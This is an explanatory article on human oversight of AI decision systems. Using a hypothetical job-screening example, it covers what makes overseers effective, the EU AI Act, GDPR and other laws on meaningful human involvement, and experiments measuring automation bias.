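# Human oversight of deployed AI systems: designated overseers, authority to override, and documented competence

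## What human oversight of a working AI system involves

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring the system while it is in use, judging its outputs and intervening where needed. People do this work in places such as hospitals, banks, benefit offices and personnel departments, where software makes or shapes decisions and the organisation does not want it to run unsupervised. Some laws now require oversight. The best known is the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act's heavier duties, including oversight, apply to certain categories of system, which it calls high-risk.

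Researchers have also adopted two terms from the Act. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The deployer assigns oversight to a person, the overseer. The affected person is the subject of a decision based partly on the system's output.

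In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 1,200 job applications a week and buys software to screen them. The software recommends rejecting 900 applicants, but 45 of them met the employer's own criteria and should have had an interview. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the applicants are the affected persons. The overseer is a recruiter whom the employer has told to watch over the screening. The 45 wrong recommendations are hard for the recruiter to find because they look much like the 855 right ones.

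### What oversight is, and what people confuse it with

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically one with authority to influence the system's actions or their consequences. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight must be deliberate, which means someone must assign the role, train the person and give the role a place in the organisation. An employee who happens to notice an odd rejection while looking for something else is therefore not exercising oversight.

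An overseer's job is to reduce the harm an AI system does, and redoing the system's work is only one way to do that. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, which allowed about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They thought other approaches were better, such as working out where the system was weak and checking there, or concentrating on borderline grades.

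Reviewing a decision after a complaint is different again, because the affected person has to start the review. Crick (2026) points out in *Human rights in the loop* that a rejected applicant may not know that software played a part. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, wants notice, reasons and redress designed together with monitoring, while granting that they serve a different purpose. If two of the 45 applicants complain, a complaints procedure can help only those two. A recruiter who rechecks last week's rejections without waiting for a complaint is still overseeing the system, though perhaps too late to help those applicants.

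Before release, a provider can test the software on sample applications to estimate how often it errs, but those tests cannot identify which of this week's 900 recommendations are wrong. The estimate also becomes outdated when the jobs or the applicants change. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on oversight during operation because a person can still step in at that stage before an output takes effect.

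### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are common terms in this field, but people use them loosely. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the spatial metaphor hides a difference in causation. A person in the loop, whom they liken to a gate, is constitutive of the decision because there is no decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop, whom they liken to a switch, is corrective and stands outside a process that runs to its end by default, with the power to stop or change it.

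Suppose the recruiter is ill on Friday. If the employer has built a gate, 900 rejection letters wait until Monday, but if it has built a switch, all 900 go out, including 45 that are wrong. An older scale of automation levels, which Baum and Laux discuss, puts "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" on neighbouring rungs, although the difference between them is large for the applicants.

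A gate is not necessarily the safer design, and the person at it is not necessarily overseeing the system. Suppose the recruiter must click "approve" before each letter goes out, and clicks 900 times in an hour, at four seconds a letter, without opening a file. The recruiter is in the loop by any definition, because no letter goes out without the click. But the recruiter provides no oversight, so all 45 wrong rejections are still sent.

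Baum and Laux describe the reverse case, a safety operator in a warehouse where robots find their own way and pick their own items. The operator follows camera feeds and overall figures on a dashboard, and steps in when their judgement of the warehouse calls for it. The operator is not in the loop, because thousands of robot movements happen without their contribution, but they are still overseeing the system, given the preparation and the means to intervene.

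Baum and Laux hold that an overseer, in that role, is always on the loop, even when the same person also approves each output. This is stricter than ordinary usage, but it reflects a real problem. Approving letters is part of running the process, and a recruiter who spends the week getting letters out is badly placed to ask whether they should go out at all. Where one person has to do both jobs, Baum and Laux suggest that somebody else should review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the system should show the approver where independent benchmarks differ from the approver's judgement.

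### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues ask what a person needs in order to reduce risk reliably. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The easiest way to see what each condition contributes is to imagine the recruiter without it but with the other three.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. Without it, the recruiter spots a wrong rejection and changes the entry to "interview", but the mailing software uses the original list and sends the rejection letter anyway. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls such as a stop button that does not work. The power an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that assesses university applications,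 it may be enough that the overseer can overrule or disregard an output and report the problem to the provider.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and how to fix it. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores applicants' suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, with more of them when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A recruiter who sees only a low score will think the candidate is weak, but one who also sees the transcript's error rate can recognize that the recording may be the problem.

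*Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. The recruiter now has the full file and a working override, but this is the seven-hundredth file of the week and the recruiter is no longer taking in the words. Drunkenness or lack of sleep would have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues also count work so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander as a cause of losing self-control, so this condition depends at least as much on how the employer designs the job as on who fills it.

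*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do what the role is for. Suppose the recruiter also has to keep the interview list short and strong. Reinstating applicants the software wrongly rejected lengthens the list, and some of them look weaker on paper than the people already on it. The recruiter is alert, sees the error and could correct it, but leaves it to protect the list. An overseer can also do active harm, for instance by overruling the software whenever it favours applicants from a group the overseer dislikes.

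In the first three cases and the conflict over the interview list, the employer sees the same result, qualified people turned away. But the fixes are different. They are a change to the mailing software, more information on the screen, shorter reviewing sessions, and different targets. Telling the recruiter to be more careful helps with almost none of these problems.

The main limit of this account, which Sterz and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't specify how much of each condition is enough. They keep words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose because settings differ. They treat competence as something that makes the four conditions more likely to hold, not as a fifth condition. They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a recruiter whose override does nothing is not morally responsible for the letters that go out, even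 if the organisation chart suggests otherwise. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. An employer needs both views, because a count of harms can show that oversight is failing but not which condition is missing.

### Automation bias and the three rates

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, or to miss a problem because the machine missed it. The recruiter may approve a rejection without checking it because the software is usually right, or may overlook a garbled transcript because the software raised no warning. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely with reliable systems, where it is rational to turn one's attention to other work. The screening software is right in 19 of every 20 rejections it recommends, so a recruiter who has agreed with it all morning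 has mostly been correct to do so.

Researchers describe an overseer's performance with terms from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from its absence. EBSCO's reference entry *Signal detection theory* gives the example of a hearing test, in which saying "yes" when there was a sound is a hit and saying "yes" to silence is a false alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight, where the signal is a faulty output. The hit rate is then the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer rejects. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the overseer replaces with a human decision, rightly or wrongly.

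The override rate is the easiest of the three to collect, because nobody has to know which outputs were wrong. It is also the least informative. Here are four imaginary recruiters, counting only the 900 recommended rejections:

| What the recruiter does | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overrides 45 files picked at random | about 5% | about 5% | 5% |
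| Overrides exactly the 45 wrong ones | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Overrides everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third recruiters have the same override rate, but one of them is guessing. The last recruiter has a perfect hit rate but makes the software useless. A high hit rate shows skill only when the false-alarm rate is low, since an overseer can always catch more errors by objecting more often. An overseer may have the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones without the willingness to object, or the reverse.

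### What people want oversight for

Catching mistakes, the purpose assumed so far, is often only part of what the employer wants from the recruiter. In *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who insist on a human rarely say what that person is supposed to do, and they list nine possible roles. Correcting errors is one. Others include shutting the system down in an emergency, giving reasons that make a decision legitimate, protecting the dignity of the person it concerns, carrying the liability, slowing the process down, and even preserving a job. Several of these have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator might accept a less accurate system for the sake of one of them.

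The different purposes of oversight require different things of the recruiter. Protecting applicants from discrimination requires comparing groups over many weeks, which nobody can do by reviewing one file at a time. Holding someone accountable for the outcome requires that they have a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The study suggests that knowledge and control may matter less where the only aim is better performance. That seems doubtful for a task like screening, because a recruiter who cannot recognise a wrong rejection cannot improve the results.

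Legitimacy is the easiest purpose of oversight to serve, at least for a while. A recruiter's name at the foot of the letter may reassure an applicant even if the recruiter never opened the file. Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but does not change what the system does to people.

Even an honest arrangement has to favour some purposes over others. If the recruiter signs off all 900 rejections, every applicant gets a human decision-maker, at least in form, but the recruiter may give each file too little attention to find many of the 45. If the recruiter reads only the hundred most doubtful files, they may find more of the 45, but 800 people are turned down without anyone reading their files.

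## Which laws require oversight, and from whom

An employer's oversight duties come from at least two bodies of law. Those in the EU AI Act depend on the type of system, so they apply no matter how many people the employer assigns to oversee it. Data protection law imposes special duties for decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and an employer can avoid some of these by having a person take a meaningful part in the decision.

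### Whether the system is high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, the two that matter most for oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety-related part of a product such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control.

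For the listed uses, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. In the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission takes the view that human involvement cannot change that purpose and so cannot take a system out of the high-risk class. In one of its draft examples for *Employment*, the Commission treats a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

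An exemption covers systems that do only minor work around a decision. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews and software that checks a professional licence against an official register. The human's role matters somewhat here, because it can help show that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory. But a provider cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating them automatically from their personal data. The screening software profiles 1,200 people a week, so it is high-risk.

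The guidelines are a draft, on which the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On CV screening, though, there seems to be little room for another reading.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and can specify others for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter check certain rejections. All of these measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

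Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Applied to the recruiter, they look like this:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. The recruiter might need to know that the software reads scanned CVs badly, and be able to see when scanned CVs are piling up among the rejections.
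2. Remain aware of automation bias. The Act singles out systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which is the recruiter's situation.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A low score could mean that an applicant lacks a required licence, or that the software failed to find the licence in the file.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output. To disregard a rejection is to ignore it and judge the file afresh. To override it is to replace it with an invitation to interview. To reverse it, after the letter has gone out, is to withdraw the letter and reopen the application.
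5. Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If the recruiter halts the screening but the mailing software goes on sending letters it has already queued, the state is not safe.

The second item is the weakest. People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, and a provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. The list deals fairly fully with two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, causal power and epistemic access. It addresses self-control only through automation bias, and it does not address intentions. That is understandable in a rule about product design, because a software company cannot stop an employer from rewarding recruiters for short interview lists.

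Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. The Act does not require a second person to confirm the recruiter's decisions.

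### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the employer's duties as deployer. The main one is to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and to give them the "necessary support". For a recruiter with 900 recommendations to consider, that support would most obviously include time, but the Act does not mention time or set a maximum caseload. It also does not define "necessary" or require a certificate or an exam.

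The employer must also use the software according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it operates. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to that purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the system may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, the employer must notify the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

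Article 26 leaves the employer free to organise its own staff and resources. The employer can choose one recruiter or a team, and have them read every file or watch the overall pattern. This freedom is sensible because workplaces differ so much, but two employers could run the same software with very different oversight and both plausibly argue that they comply.

An employer can also become a provider unintentionally, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead of using specialist software. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, including design for oversight. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, however, if the chatbot company markets its product for practically any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product is already high-risk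 and the chatbot company is its provider. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's own examples promote them.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. An original provider must now give the new provider technical documentation, information on known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction may therefore have to comply with Article 14 for a system whose workings it cannot inspect.

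The same regulation softened Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and the new text expressly frees them from guaranteeing any particular level in any individual. EU lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason. The requirements for overseers in Articles 14 and 26 did not change, so an employer will still need a recruiter with the necessary competence to oversee the screening.

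### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The amending regulation moved their start date for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in products, the date is 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready, so *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing on the legal website Legal 500, warns companies not to plan on another extension.

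If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation's preamble makes clear that this exemption applies by type and model. If the software company sells the first copy of its screening product in October 2027 and never redesigns it, an employer that buys another copy in 2029 would owe none of the duties in Article 26, because the exemption covers deployers as well as providers. A public authority, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

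How much the exemption matters depends on how often providers redesign their systems. Companies update this kind of software constantly, and a major redesign would end the exemption. But the rule also gives providers a reason to keep an old design, including its poor controls for the overseer.

Machinery is a second gap. The amending regulation moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and directed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's separate machinery law by August 2028. The provisions to be carried over include Article 14 but not Article 26. Robot manufacturers will therefore have to design for oversight, but a warehouse operator using the robots will have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer. Workplace safety law may impose a similar duty.

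Under Article 99, a deployer that fails in its Article 26 duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a provider that does not comply with Article 14. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms.

Employers lack detailed guidance on how to comply. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but its 2026 draft covers only classification and leaves guidance on the duties for later. The European standard on human oversight is also still a draft. An employer preparing for December 2027 therefore has the wording of the Act but little official help with what "necessary competence" means for a recruiter.

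### The separate test in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018, so the employer must already comply with it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

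An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, its safeguards must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber with Article 22.

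Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated. If a person genuinely weighs the software's recommendation before rejecting an applicant, the article does not apply. The test is meaningful human involvement. European data protection authorities explained in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

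The Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

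The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its main reason was that, if only the lender's step counted, the lender would be unable to explain the score to the applicant, and the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

The judgment weakens the position of an employer that relies on a recruiter's click as its human decision. SCHUFA was an outside company selling scores, whereas the employer runs its own screening. But the Court considered what in fact determines the outcome rather than who formally takes the last step, and a recruiter who approves all 900 recommendations draws on them about as strongly as anyone could. The Court did not say how much reliance is too much, and a recruiter's override rate alone cannot settle that question.

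This part of the GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed amending the GDPR alongside the AI Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the privacy amendments were still under negotiation after the AI amendments became law.

### The British version

Britain kept a national version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026, the date that Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gives for most of the data protection reforms. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or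 do not count as meaningful involvement.

The larger change is that an organisation in Britain may now take most significant decisions about people by solely automated means, if it meets the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions only for decisions that use special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion.

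On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, its draft guidance on the new articles. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft says the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis for the output, and be able to challenge or override it. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* calls CV screening and candidate ranking a textbook example of automated decision-making.

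The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026 and had planned to publish a final version that summer, but its page still presents the text as a draft. It has promised to withdraw the previous guidance once the new text is final, so employers can check whether the old guidance is still in place. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) notes that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, was also still to come in November 2026.

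### What an employer gains by adding a person

Under the earlier ICO guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a process is not solely automated if someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it to the individual. The employer then doesn't need any of the three legal grounds in the EU's Article 22, or have to provide the special safeguards in either the EU or the UK version. Ordinary data protection rules still apply, but the applicant loses the specific right to have a human reconsider the decision.

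That is a fair exchange if a human really reviewed the file the first time. The recruiter can click through the week's 900 recommendations in an hour, but spending five minutes on each file would take 75 hours, roughly the work of two full-time recruiters. An employer that can pass off clicking through as real review saves 74 hours of work a week and also avoids the safeguards.

The 45 wrongly rejected applicants lose the most when the recruiter clicks through without reading their files. If no recruiter were involved, they would have a right to contest the decision and get a human to intervene. If the recruiter truly read the files, some of them would get interviews. When the recruiter only clicks, they get neither the interviews nor the right to contest, as long as nobody challenges the employer's claim that a person was involved.

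The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and the ICO has specifically asked recruiters to make it more consistent. But a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the person who signed the letter spent five minutes on the file or four seconds. Organisations will probably remain tempted to review decisions only cursorily until regulators ask for records of what reviewers did as well as a reviewer's name.

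Britain's relaxed rules may make employers less tempted to pretend that a person makes their hiring decisions, because they can often automate those decisions lawfully if they offer the safeguards. But more applicants will get their first decision from software alone, and a person will read their file only if they object, which many won't do.

### The main rules elsewhere

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs the federal government's own use of AI. It does not apply to private employers. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it, although senior officials can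 grant waivers. The practices include human oversight and intervention suited to the use, and training and assessment for the people who operate the AI, where the memorandum names automation bias as a hazard.

California addresses oversight through data protection law. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring. Businesses that use such technology must generally give notice beforehand, explain on request how it works, and let people opt out, with some exceptions. They must comply from 1 January 2027.

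California's definition of human involvement is the most precise of those discussed here. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A business that fails any of these requirements is using the technology without human involvement. A business that meets all three is outside these rules, which creates the same incentive as in Europe. But businesses have less room to exploit vague wording, because a recruiter who never opens the file clearly fails the second requirement.

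Colorado's requirements are less certain. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI placed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers. A person who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review where technically feasible, but the act did not require anyone to oversee the system as it ran. In 2025 legislators postponed the act's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and proposals to replace it followed. A company that hires in Colorado should check the statute now in force before relying on these provisions.

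South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, requires companies that supply high-impact AI, or products and services based on it, to have people manage and supervise it. They must also keep documents showing the measures they took. Recruitment is among the high-impact uses. The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer it to others, so they may not cover an employer that only uses a purchased tool on its own applicants. The government has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

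| Rule | Who must act | Authority the human needs | Competence the organisation must show | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | System must let the overseer disregard, override, reverse and stop | System must let the overseer understand its limits and interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | "Necessary" authority, undefined | "Necessary" competence and training, with no set test | Same dates |
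| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation taking the decision | Power to change the decision, if the involvement is to count | Ability to assess the case, with no set test | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisation taking the decision | Real power to challenge or override, in the ICO's draft | Understanding of the basis for the output, in the ICO's draft | 5 February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | Training and assessment of operators | April 2026 |
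| California's automated decision rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Authority to make or change the decision, if the involvement is to count | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Developers and deployers | Human review on appeal, where feasible | None specified | 30 June 2026 as postponed in 2025; check for later changes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop or supply the AI | Management and supervision, not defined further in the act | None specified in the act | 22 January 2026 |

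The table's fourth column contains the least. M-25-21 comes closest to requiring an organisation to test its overseers, but the agency decides what the assessment consists of. None of these rules sets a hit rate, so an employer could meet every requirement in the table without knowing how many of the 45 its recruiter finds.

### The job-screening example under these rules

If the employer is in an EU country and has the recruiter read the hundred most doubtful files while the software rejects the other 800 applicants by itself, the pressing concern in December 2026 is data protection law, which applies to each decision separately. The recruiter's review means that the hundred applicants have had a human decision, but the other 800 have still had a solely automated one.

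The employer therefore needs a legal ground for 800 automated rejections a week. Explicit consent is doubtful, because people who want a job cannot freely refuse. Necessity for a contract is more promising. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a popular post may need automation to produce a shortlist. It is debatable whether 1,200 a week is enough to justify automation, particularly if two more recruiters could read the files. Even with a legal ground, the employer must tell the 800 rejected applicants how to contest the result and reach a human.

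An employer in Britain with the same arrangement needs no special ground for the 800, as long as the software uses no special category data. The employer needs to check this, because CVs often mention an illness, a religious charity or a trade union. It also owes the 800 the safeguards in Article 22C. In California, the business would have to treat the 800 as subject to automated decision technology from January 2027, and to offer the notice, explanation and any opt-out that the state's rules require.

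From 2 December 2027, the AI Act's duties will also apply, unless the software is an older, unchanged model. They cover the whole system, including the hundred files that the recruiter reads. The employer will have to assign oversight of the screening to someone competent, with authority over all 900 recommendations, and keep the logs. If it hires two more recruiters and has a person read every file, it can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act will stay the same.

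## How well people catch an AI system's errors

Experiments give some idea of how many of the 45 wrong rejections a recruiter is likely to catch. Researchers typically show people a series of cases with an AI system's suggestions, make sure some are wrong, and count how often people accept the wrong ones. Reviewers in three such experiments caught between a fifth and two-thirds of the errors.

### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

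For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for assessing breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

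The researchers in this experiment prepared the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, so *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice. But the experiment shows that experience reduces automation bias without removing it.

Another mammography experiment suggests that the bias works partly by making people look less closely. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the typical reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly given the all-clear. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. If recruiters behave the same way, they will read a file less closely once the software has marked it as a rejection, and may miss the evidence that the software was wrong.

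A study of knee scans is more encouraging. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, tested a working AI system that detects tears in the anterior cruciate ligament. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with the AI and once without. The researchers randomised the order and left two weeks between rounds. The clinicians' accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it, and those with no specialist training in sports medicine gained the most.

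The clinicians still made 290 mistakes with the AI's help. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Asking overseers whether they suffer from automation bias is therefore probably a poor way to detect it.

We can calculate how many of the AI's errors the clinicians caught from the study's breakdown of all 8,000 assisted readings. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of those. Without the AI, they had got about 77% of the same readings right, so the AI made them somewhat worse on the scans where a human check mattered most. When the AI was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis less than 1% of the time.

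*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured error-catching more directly. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by moving some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these were clear enough to use in the analysis. They had warned participants that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them, but had not mentioned the planted errors.

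The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. They were also worse at spotting undeserved criticism (40%) than undeserved praise (51%), which is discouraging for the recruiter, who has to find undeserved rejections.

The experts seldom changed their scores after noticing an error. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Leaving a score unchanged did little harm in the experiment, because the experts had given their scores before seeing the AI's. In the screening example, doing nothing lets the AI's rejection stand, so the letter goes out even if the recruiter has doubts.

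| Experiment | Reviewers | How often the AI was wrong | Reviewers' success when it was wrong | Reviewers' errors when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 cases | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience | 18% to 20% rated wrongly |
| Wang and colleagues | 40 clinicians | About 9% of readings | About 67% diagnosed correctly | Under 1% diagnosed wrongly |
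| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 26 planted errors, compared with 80 correct scores | 44% flagged | 10% flagged |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The clinicians in the knee study had a narrow question with a definite answer, and they answered it well unaided. Teaching quality is harder to judge, and the experts often disagreed before they saw the AI's scores. One researcher also set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments. Judging whether an applicant deserves an interview is probably more like scoring a teaching video than finding a torn ligament.

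If the recruiter did as well as these experts and acted on every doubt, about 20 of the 45 wrongly rejected applicants would get an interview. The recruiter would also overturn about 86 of the 855 correct rejections, so only about one in five overrides would be right.

### When the reviewers are recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment closer to the screening example. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were members of the public who had already completed a task. Job applicants had added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and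 loan applicants had decided how much of a sum to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

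The warning did not make participants more sceptical. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either system.

The discriminatory AI still changed whom they chose. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But people can reject nearly half of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias if they accept the biased ones. An employer that saw such a high override rate might wrongly conclude that its recruiters were correcting the software's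 bias.

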